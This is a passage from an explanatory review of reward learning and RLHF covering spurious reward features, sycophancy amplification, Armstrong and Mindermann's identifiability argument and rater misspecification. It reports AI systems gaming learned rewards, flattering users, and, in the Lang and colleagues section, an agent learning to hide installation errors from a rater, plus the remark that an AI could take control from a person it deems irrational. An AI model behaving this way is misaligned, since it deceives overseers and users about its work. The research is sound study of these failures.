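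The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed is not part of that task's true reward, but it was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning took the speed far beyond anything in that data. In Feeding, the reward should have depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward tracked the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two measures agree, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved Reacher but not Feeding, where the faulty input was relevant but in the wrong form.

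More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. The problem doesn't occur in every task. In a running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the largest data set correctly scored the expert policy higher.

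Two further results raise problems for standard practice. In theory, a rater's mistakes reveal how large the differences in reward are, but this assumes unlimited data covering every possible step. When Tien and colleagues simulated a Boltzmann-rational rater who mislabelled under 3% of pairs, test accuracy stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were much worse. RLHF also relies on penalties for drift. When the researchers penalised the policy for leaving the training data, it exploited flaws in the penalty too, and performance fell further.

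### The same pattern in text

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a close parallel in early language reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-back comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy on one of the reward models widened the disagreement. The preference data had settled how to score familiar cases, but the scores for unfamiliar ones still depended on the random seed.

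If the errors are accidents, averaging the scores of several reward models, called an *ensemble*, should cancel some of the errors. Some ways of combining scores, such as taking the median, require the free constant for each prompt to be roughly the same in every member. Eisenstein and colleagues arranged this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero. They picked summaries with the reward models and used a larger one to measure how often the picks beat the original model's output. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five.

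Ensembles can't remove an error that every member makes. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's score, about half of all responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length. The lists are more worrying, because a developer who had searched the preference data for features associated with preferred responses would not have found lists among them. Later work has mostly reduced the computation ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that put several scoring heads on one shared network or average the parameters of several reward models, but sharing more of the network seems likely to make shared errors more common.

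Current reward models are far more accurate but still have spurious features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader on the standard benchmark RewardBench2 and, for comparison, an older model based on DeBERTa.

| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Expand a correct maths answer from about 170 words to about 480 | The older model picked it over a wrong answer more often, several newer ones less often |
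| Stated doubt | Begin the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model gets right | The wrong answer won in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Answer order | Move the correct answer to another position | Results shifted by 2% to 28% |
| AI style | Compare the score with how typical the text is of a particular language model | Correlations of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

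The length result shows how hard it is to fix a reward by changing the data. Developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the old preference for long answers, but some of those models now score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such dependence. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a standard reward model's accuracy on familiar test data fell by 11.4 points when the researchers added a spurious prefix to some responses. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than chance in the hardest style-controlled comparisons.

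### Removing one feature at a time

Once developers know about a spurious feature, they can try to subtract it. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, then took the difference to get a direction that represents length. Removing the part of each activation along this direction, just before the network computes its score, reduced the length bias. The same method worked for stated doubt and, in three of the five models, for answer order, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by less than one point. It failed for agreement with the user, because whatever reduced the reward model's agreement with mistaken users also reduced its agreement with users who were right.

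A fix that works on the reward may still harm the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model using one of the same reward models, with and without a penalty for each extra token.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
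| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted the optimisation from length to confidence, since hedging takes extra words and reward models score it poorly. That is plausible, but the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy. Answers may also be less accurate simply because they are shorter, in which case part of the problem was that the penalty was too strong.

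They also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful fix from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The proof uses four cases with identical test data, rewards and fixes but different reference models. Optimisation gives a good result in some cases and a bad one in others, because the policy that RLHF produces depends on the reference model as well as the reward, and the test set may contain no information about that model.

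Testing a fix requires optimising against the corrected reward, then measuring the quality of the resulting responses and other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published fixes, and none came with all the evidence this requires. Training a policy takes more compute than running a benchmark, but picking the best of many sampled responses can substitute for training and takes less.

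### Features that people can read

The classical remedy was to choose the features by hand, as Abbeel and Ng did. A reward function without colour as an input can't put a weight on it. Good features also make learning easier. In the itch-scratching task, the network had all the low-level information about contact and force but never learned what counted as a scratch. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch, performance rose sharply.

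The drawback is that somebody has to think of everything that matters. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward gave 97.3% success, hiding the food from the reward model cut success to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward did the task 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed this information, not the robot.

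PARED, the eight-feature method of Wiliński and colleagues, in effect returns to this older remedy. Its score combines the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products using 44 weights, which is few enough for a person to read.

After a first fit to the demonstrations and the model's own responses, the reward had large positive weights on length. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. When the researchers kept this reward fixed and trained a fine-tuned model on it, responses grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By the end of training, the reward scored a demonstration above one of the model's own responses only about 8% of the time.

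| Reward | Win rate, reward fixed | Win rate, reward refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| All eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Length left out | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting means comparing the demonstrations with the model's latest responses at intervals during training. Once responses become too long, length no longer distinguishes the demonstrations, so its weight in the reward changes. This kept the average response near 648 tokens. Refitting also adds variety to the data where the current reward is going wrong. But leaving length out of the reward worked almost as well without refitting, so most of the damage came from using length as an input.

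PARED is less transparent than its short list of features suggests. Another language model scores helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and that model may itself rely on spurious features. A reader can easily see the weight on "helpfulness", but not what raises the helpfulness score.

One response is to use many more features, each narrower. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's long document on how its Claude models should behave into a rubric of 329 items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored responses on each item and ranked the same responses with the document as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weight for each item to the rankings. With Google's Gemma 3 as the judge, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the document explicitly discourages it. The researchers could see this weight,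 which would not have been possible in an ordinary reward model, and replace it with a penalty. This made the trained model's ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested the effect of biased preference labels by changing labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently but none for the direction of the difference, so the reward could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes. As they acknowledge, the same property is a weakness when the missing item is something people want, and optimisation can still exploit any behaviour the rubric omits. Their experiments selected responses from fixed pools, which put less pressure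 on the reward than full reinforcement learning would.

### Saying what matters

A rater can rule out a spurious feature by explaining a choice. "I prefer this one because it picks up the large box" removes the ambiguity about colour without the rater having to compare new boxes. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues convert such a reason into a direction in the space where their network represents trajectories. They then train the network to predict the rater's choice from the part of the representation along this direction, with little or no influence from the rest. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed, for example when the boxes swapped colours.

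Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply a similar idea to demonstrations. Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, near a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state, which includes the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects. A user demonstrates a path and adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop".

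First, a large language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list is the *relevance mask*. For the laptop instruction, the model should mark the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant.

Training then fits a reward that depends on both the state and the instruction. The quantity it minimises is

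L = L_IRL + λ · Σ (1 − m_j) · |r(s_j′) − r(s)|

The first term is the ordinary maximum-entropy IRL loss, which is low when the demonstrated paths are likely under the reward. In the second, m_j is the mask's entry for number j, and s_j′ is the state s with random noise added to that number alone. The sum runs over all the states and all 19 numbers, and λ sets its weight. Relevant numbers have m_j = 1 and add nothing to the sum. Suppose the instruction is about the laptop, and a random shift in the person's position changes the reward from 3.0 to 3.4. This adds 0.4 to the sum, so training makes the reward depend less on where the person is.

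The language model sometimes marks a relevant number as irrelevant. The loss only discourages the reward from using that number, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still override the mask. A simpler design that set the masked numbers to zero would lose the information entirely. With masks from the language model, zeroing did poorly, while the loss still outperformed a baseline that uses language much as Fu's group did. That baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable performance.

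People also give instructions like "Stay away" without saying what to stay away from. The demonstration can supply the missing part. Before making the mask, Masked IRL gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks what command would explain the difference. If the demonstrated path bends around the table, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". If the path avoids several things, the language model can return several candidates.

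Over five rounds of tests, this step recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. An answer counted as correct if any of its candidates matched, which was only slightly generous because answers averaged 1.12 candidates. The masks' F1 score rose from 0.670 with the vague instructions to 0.783 with the completed ones, compared with 0.882 for instructions that were clear from the start. The gain came from marking fewer irrelevant numbers as relevant, while the share of relevant numbers correctly marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%.

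These tests were narrow, with one task and simulated users who cared about at most five things, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. The tests of vague instructions covered only six preferences, to be near or far from the table, the laptop or the person. For those tests, the researchers trained the reward models on the most accurate of the five rounds of completed instructions. On a real robot arm, the method cut the loss from choosing a worse path by 44.8% compared with the baseline, but the robot only chose from a set of existing paths. It never searched freely for the path with the highest reward, the step that exposed the bad rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

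Masked IRL also needs a list of numbers to mask, which a chatbot's response doesn't have. To test for sycophancy without one, Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's stated opinion from the prompt, generate new responses and have a language model judge whether the substance has changed. This is the same test as adding noise to the person's position, but someone first has to suspect that the opinion matters.

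## Telling goals apart from mistakes

Suppose the household robot sees its owner carry a cup out of the kitchen, stop in the hall to answer the phone and leave the cup there. The owner may have wanted the cup in the hall, or may have been taking it to the bathroom and forgotten it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this question by assuming a rule for how people choose, such as Boltzmann rationality, in which mistakes are random. But people also repeat the same mistake, and an owner who forgets the cup whenever the phone rings behaves like one who wants it in the hall.

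In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer about a person's goals from their behaviour if we don't assume a rule for how goals lead to actions.

### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R is what the person wants. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The result is a policy π, so

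p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which sets aside the problem of limited data.

Even then, behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So whatever a robot does, its loss under some reward that fits the data is at least half of the largest possible loss.

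Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor), which is how scientists normally reject contrived ones, doesn't rule out a planner that ignores the reward. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces p and R needs only one more short instruction, to apply p to R, to produce π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Three "degenerate" pairs contain very little besides π, so they are among the simplest that fit. The table shows these three, along with the intended pair and its reverse.

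| Pair | What the owner wants | How the owner chooses | What a robot with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The cup in the bathroom | Plans well, but forgets when the phone rings | Take the cup to the bathroom |
| Degenerate: zero reward | Nothing | Follows π regardless | Anything |
| Degenerate: greedy | To do whatever π prescribes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the owner, including the forgetting |
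| Degenerate: anti-greedy | To avoid whatever π prescribes | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything the owner would not do |
| Reversed | The cup anywhere but the bathroom | Plans as in the intended pair, but for the opposite of what they want | Keep the cup out of the bathroom |

The reversed pair puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and adding them makes the program hardly any longer. The formula for Boltzmann rationality has the same symmetry, since (−β) · (−r) = β · r. Researchers exclude the reversed reward by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want.

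Opposite goals can also produce the same action in a sensible person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are so strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems so confident.

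Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only because we assume she pursues her goals sensibly. Watching the same person in several environments can narrow down the reward if we know the planner, but it need not help if we don't. The policy π already covers every situation, and each pair in the table reproduces all of it, so in any other house the owner with the reversed reward would walk the same routes as an owner whose reward isn't reversed.

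### How strong is the simplicity argument?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but that amount can be enormous. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair, and Occam's razor would then select that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, need only short programs. They rely on intuition to judge how short these programs must be. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the submitted version objected that the extra length could be large and that the paper should give an upper limit.

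The choice of language matters even for the reversed pair. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the reversed pair starts out about a thousand times less probable. But a language whose basic operation is to minimise rather than maximise could make the reversed pair more probable, and no fact about the owner determines which language to use.

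A second weak point is the claim that any "reasonable" pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They point out that such a pair must specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures, and an argument can change a person's judgements.

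These reasons show that the intended pair is complex, but the relevant question is whether it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains contain something like goals and use them to make plans, that program may contain the intended pair. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the intended pair too, plus a little extra. Preferring simple theories works well in physics, even though physics has similar degenerate theories, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. The comparison is imperfect, because a physicist mainly needs correct predictions, while a robot that predicts its owner perfectly could still have the wrong goal.

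The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproven. The more basic result, that behaviour alone rules out no reward, does not depend on it. To choose between pairs, we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

### Ninety flattering choices in a hundred

Suppose a user describes a business plan to a chatbot, and a rater compares two responses. One praises the plan, and the other correctly explains that it will lose money. Over many such comparisons, the rater picks the flattering response 90 times in 100. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the flattering response a reward that is higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2.

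This calculation assumes that the rater picks flattery only because they value it. Suppose instead that flattery also sways the rater, making them more likely to choose it without making it worth any more to them. Then

P(flattering over accurate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + s)))

where v is how much more the rater values the flattering response and s is the strength of the sway. The choices reveal only that v + s is about 2.2.

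| Account of the rater | v | s | Predicted choices of flattery | Response to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values flattery | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | Flattering |
| Values both equally, and is swayed | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | Either |
| Values accuracy, and is strongly swayed | −1 | 3.2 | 90% | Accurate |

More comparisons would not show how to divide the total between v and s. Removing spurious features would not help either, because the rater does respond to flattery. Ordinary reward modelling sets s to 0, so it always treats the rater as valuing flattery.

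The opposite error also does harm. Some people who share a plan do want encouragement, and a developer who dismisses their choices as mistakes would be overruling them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI that serves a person's inferred goals but regards the person as irrational has a reason to take control away from them.

### Sycophancy in trained models

Language models tend to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models gave up their own answer for the user's 58.2% of the time, and approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Human raters' choices are one likely cause. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that both raters and models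 trained on their choices often preferred sycophantic responses to truthful corrections.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training turns such a preference into behaviour. If a model flatters half the time before training, the usual RLHF formula predicts that a reward advantage of 2.2 will raise this to 90%, and that training twice as strongly will raise it to almost 99%. A model that is already confident of the facts is largely protected, because if it flatters only one time in 1,000 before training, the weaker training still leaves it below one time in 100.

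To test real reward models, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-reward response from several made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the majority, where corrections scored higher.

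Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they prefer a supportive response, even if they don't share the user's mistaken belief, or because they share that belief and think the response is right. They predict that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Comparing these prompt writers' labels with those of independent raters could test this. It would also help to separate false beliefs from a liking for support, but would not show whether that liking is a goal or a mistake.

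They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. In the business-plan example, the penalty would be 2.2, which cancels flattery's advantage. This amounts to choosing the middle row of the table, where the rater values both responses equally. The penalty keeps flattery at the level it had before training, which may not be the level the user wants.

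Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, and wrote longer replies. A developer who asks users which chatbot they like therefore still has to decide whether enjoyment or learning better reflects what they want.

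Measuring sycophancy requires similar decisions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls it "regressive" when a model drops a correct answer under pressure from the user and "progressive" when it drops a wrong one, although the model gives in both times. *Social sycophancy* notes that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least on a test of social validation. Sycophancy is clearest when a model is inconsistent, such as when it tells each side in a dispute that it is morally right. Even then, we have to assume that the model should apply the same moral standard to both.

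### Raters who cannot see everything

A rater can also choose the worse response because part of what the model did is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of a rater who sees only some of the evidence, forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the average reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, so it rewards behaviour that looks good to the rater.

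In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The rater may conclude that the agent never attempted the installation, and prefer that to a visible failure. RLHF then teaches the agent to hide errors. The researchers call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent's policy looks better than the alternative because the rater overestimates it more.

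In another example, a successful installation produces no message, so a sceptical rater assumes the agent did nothing. The agent learns to print a long log that proves its success, even though the rater would rather not read it. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues proved that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, any suboptimal policy that RLHF produces must show at least one of these two faults.

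Knowing what the rater believes helps to infer the reward, but can still leave it ambiguous. Suppose that a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and that the rater considers both cases equally likely. If the rater values this log at 5, honest success could be worth 6 and success with hidden errors 4, or honest success could be worth 0 and success with hidden errors 10. The rater would make the same choices under either reward, but the second encourages the agent to hide errors. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward ambiguous.

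Using many raters doesn't solve this if they all make the same mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might shift many raters' choices in the same direction. If tiredness makes all raters favour soothing answers a little more, adding more raters who are also tired only measures the shifted preference more precisely. Checks for agreement between raters would miss the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for this effect but have not yet shown that it exists.

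### Building in known mistakes

If researchers know which mistakes people make, they can include them in the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. Their model divides a reward d steps in the future by 1 + k · d. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (about 3.4 versus 3.2). A person who discounts like this plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

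In one test, a simulated person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person takes a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that allows only random mistakes infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model with inconsistent planning treats the detour as an effort to avoid temptation and assigns a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed that the person prefers the café.

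Both figures are close to even, and the detour has other explanations. The person may, for instance, have been heading to a noodle shop on the same route without knowing it was closed. The inference also depends on the normative assumption that the preference a person has from a distance is the real one and the pull of a nearby doughnut is a mistake. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard for their model but wanted later work to find alternatives.

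A known bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, while an over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, and so reveals which reward is larger. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty can reveal exactly how a person weighs one type of error against another, even if the person decides imperfectly. Both results limit the possible planners in advance, so they do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

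### Learning the mistakes

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people, including short-sighted, overconfident and inconsistent ones, moving around small grids. One method trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how each kind of person turns a reward into actions. It then used this network to infer the rewards in 1,000 new examples. Another method learned the planner and the rewards together, starting from a planner trained to imitate an optimal person.

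| Method | Share of possible reward earned, average over all 12 | Actions predicted correctly, optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. The method in that row predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The near-optimal start worked because it added the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

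Learning the planner worked better than either standard assumption, but the neural network planned poorly. When the person acted optimally, a method with an exact and correct planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while one that learned the planner from known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks of the time.

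The same idea could help with the flattered rater. Suppose a developer pays raters only for picking accurate answers, and they still pick flattering wrong ones 60% of the time. Because their goal is known, most of these choices are probably mistakes. The developer could use this test to estimate how much flattery sways the raters, then subtract that effect from their ordinary choices. But this assumes that flattery sways them equally in both settings, and payment may well make them more careful. It also assumes that during the test they want only to earn the money.

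### Judgements learned from text

People constantly infer each other's goals and mistakes, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions. Those assumptions appear throughout writing, in advice columns, novels, court judgments and apologies. A language model trained on enough text learns that someone who smokes every day while trying to quit probably doesn't want to smoke, and that someone who leaves a cup in the hall when the phone rings has probably forgotten it. It can easily reject the reversed reward.

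This is a substantial advance on Evans and colleagues' method, which required researchers to write down each mistake in advance. In practice, text supplies many of the missing assumptions, but a developer who relies on it is still choosing to trust the judgements it contains. Those judgements also conflict. For example, some writers regard eating dessert as a lapse of self-control, while others see it as part of what makes life worth living.

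A good model should predict that the rater will pick the flattering response 90% of the time, but it might also predict that the rater would want the accurate one on reflection. Both predictions can be correct, so the developer has to decide which to use as the reward.

The model's own judgement may also have learned the raters' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues see a case for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI supervision, which might avoid annotators' biases. But an AI judge can be biased too, as Gaebler and colleagues showed when they found a positive weight on sycophancy in their experiments.

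### Asking people what they want

Asking the rater what they want doesn't separate goals from mistakes, because speaking is also behaviour and the policy π includes everything the rater would say. If the rater says, "I want the accurate answer, even when it's unwelcome," that seems to support the third row of the flattery table. But each degenerate pair reproduces that statement along with the rater's choices. Under the reversed pair, the rater wants flattery and reliably says the opposite.

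How much a statement tells us depends on what we assume about the speaker. Suppose that, before a rater says anything, we think they are equally likely to value accuracy or flattery, and that 95% of people who value accuracy would say so. If only 10% of people who value flattery would also claim to value accuracy, then hearing the rater claim it raises the probability that it is true to about 90%. If 70% would claim it, because it sounds more admirable, the probability rises only to about 58%.

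People can also be wrong about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. For everyday requests, though, it is much safer to assume that people mostly know what they want and mostly say so than to assume that every choice reveals a goal. People can also say which of their choices are mistakes, which the choices alone can't show. A rater who says "I know I fall for praise, so please ignore that" gives direct evidence about s as well as v. It is harder when the same person asks for blunt criticism on Monday and rewards praise on Tuesday, because the system has to decide which one reflects the person's goal.

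## Models of how people choose

Every method that learns a reward from choices needs a formula linking what people want to what they do, and no formula fits real people exactly. Boltzmann rationality leaves out habit, short-sightedness and misplaced optimism, among other things. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed formula and real behaviour *misspecification*. If even a slight mismatch can ruin the learned reward, reward learning has a serious problem, because we will never have a perfect model of how people behave. Better models are worth the effort if the damage shrinks as they improve.

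### How reliable is the person?

The simplest thing to get wrong is β, which measures how reliable a person's choices are. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap inferred from a given choice rate is proportional to 1/β. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's when β is 1 and 2 higher when β is 0.5, because a less reliable person must have a stronger preference to pick A that often.

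The value of β hardly matters when a robot learns from one kind of feedback from one person and only needs the best policy. Halving β doubles every gap in the inferred reward, which leaves all policies in the same order. But β matters a great deal once the robot combines kinds of feedback. Suppose the owner compares video clips and prefers a delivered cup to one left in the kitchen 95% of the time. The owner also steers the robot with a joystick, and goes around the sleeping cat instead of past it 73% of the time. If β is set to 1 for the clips, β for the joystick determines how much avoiding the cat counts relative to delivering the cup, so the robot's decision depends on it.

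| β for the joystick | Value of delivering the cup | Value of letting the cat sleep | If delivery means waking the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Deliver the cup |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | Leave the cup |

Many researchers have set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues instead estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave people a known goal, asked for feedback that served it, and found the β that best explained the errors. In a study with seven users and deliberately slippery controls, they learned better rewards from demonstrations with the fitted β than with β = 1. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which the users found easy.

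Guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 2. The chance of this slip is 27% if β is 0.5, 12% if β is 1, and about 1 in 22,000 if β is 5. A robot that assumes β = 5 would practically rule out the true reward after one mistake. A robot that assumes too low a β stays uncertain for longer but does not rule out the true reward.

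Fitting β can also account for some errors that aren't random. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it helped when people were short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not when they were over-optimistic. An exact model of the bias often did much better than a fitted β.

Reward models for text combine data in a similar way. Raters may find it easier to judge which of two jokes is funnier than which of two pieces of legal advice is sounder. If they choose the better response 73% of the time in both cases, a reward model with β = 1 scores the better response 1 point higher in each pair, even if the raters care far more about the legal advice. Scores for different prompts may therefore lack a common scale as well as a common zero.

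### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from an assumed model do no harm when the data are unlimited. They used a lenient standard, which requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and a strict one, which requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

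| What the robot assumes | When the optimal policies are right | When the order of all policies is right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Never guaranteed |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | If the person takes every action sometimes, and the best actions most often | If the only error is in β |

Under the lenient standard, the Boltzmann model can work even when a person's mistakes do not follow the exponential curve at all. The robot treats the person's most common action in each situation as the best one, so it is correct as long as the person usually gets things right. It fails when the most common action is a mistake, as with an owner who puts the cup down whenever the phone rings, or a rater who is usually swayed by flattery.

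The strict standard matters whenever the robot can't reach the optimal policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. RLHF is such a case, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the trained model from reaching the highest reward.

Neither assumption is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate found the result about the discount surprising, since researchers often choose the discount fairly arbitrarily. The cause is again potential shaping, which cancels out only at the right discount. At a wrong one, it leaves an error proportional to the potential, which can be any size. For example, if the owner discounts by 0.89 and the robot assumes 0.9, a potential of 1,000 leaves an error of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 at that step, as much as the whole reward for delivering the cup.

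### Small errors with large effects

Those results only classify the learned reward as right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how wrong it can be. Their distance is 0 when two rewards put all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. If the assumed discount or model of the environment is even slightly wrong, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5.

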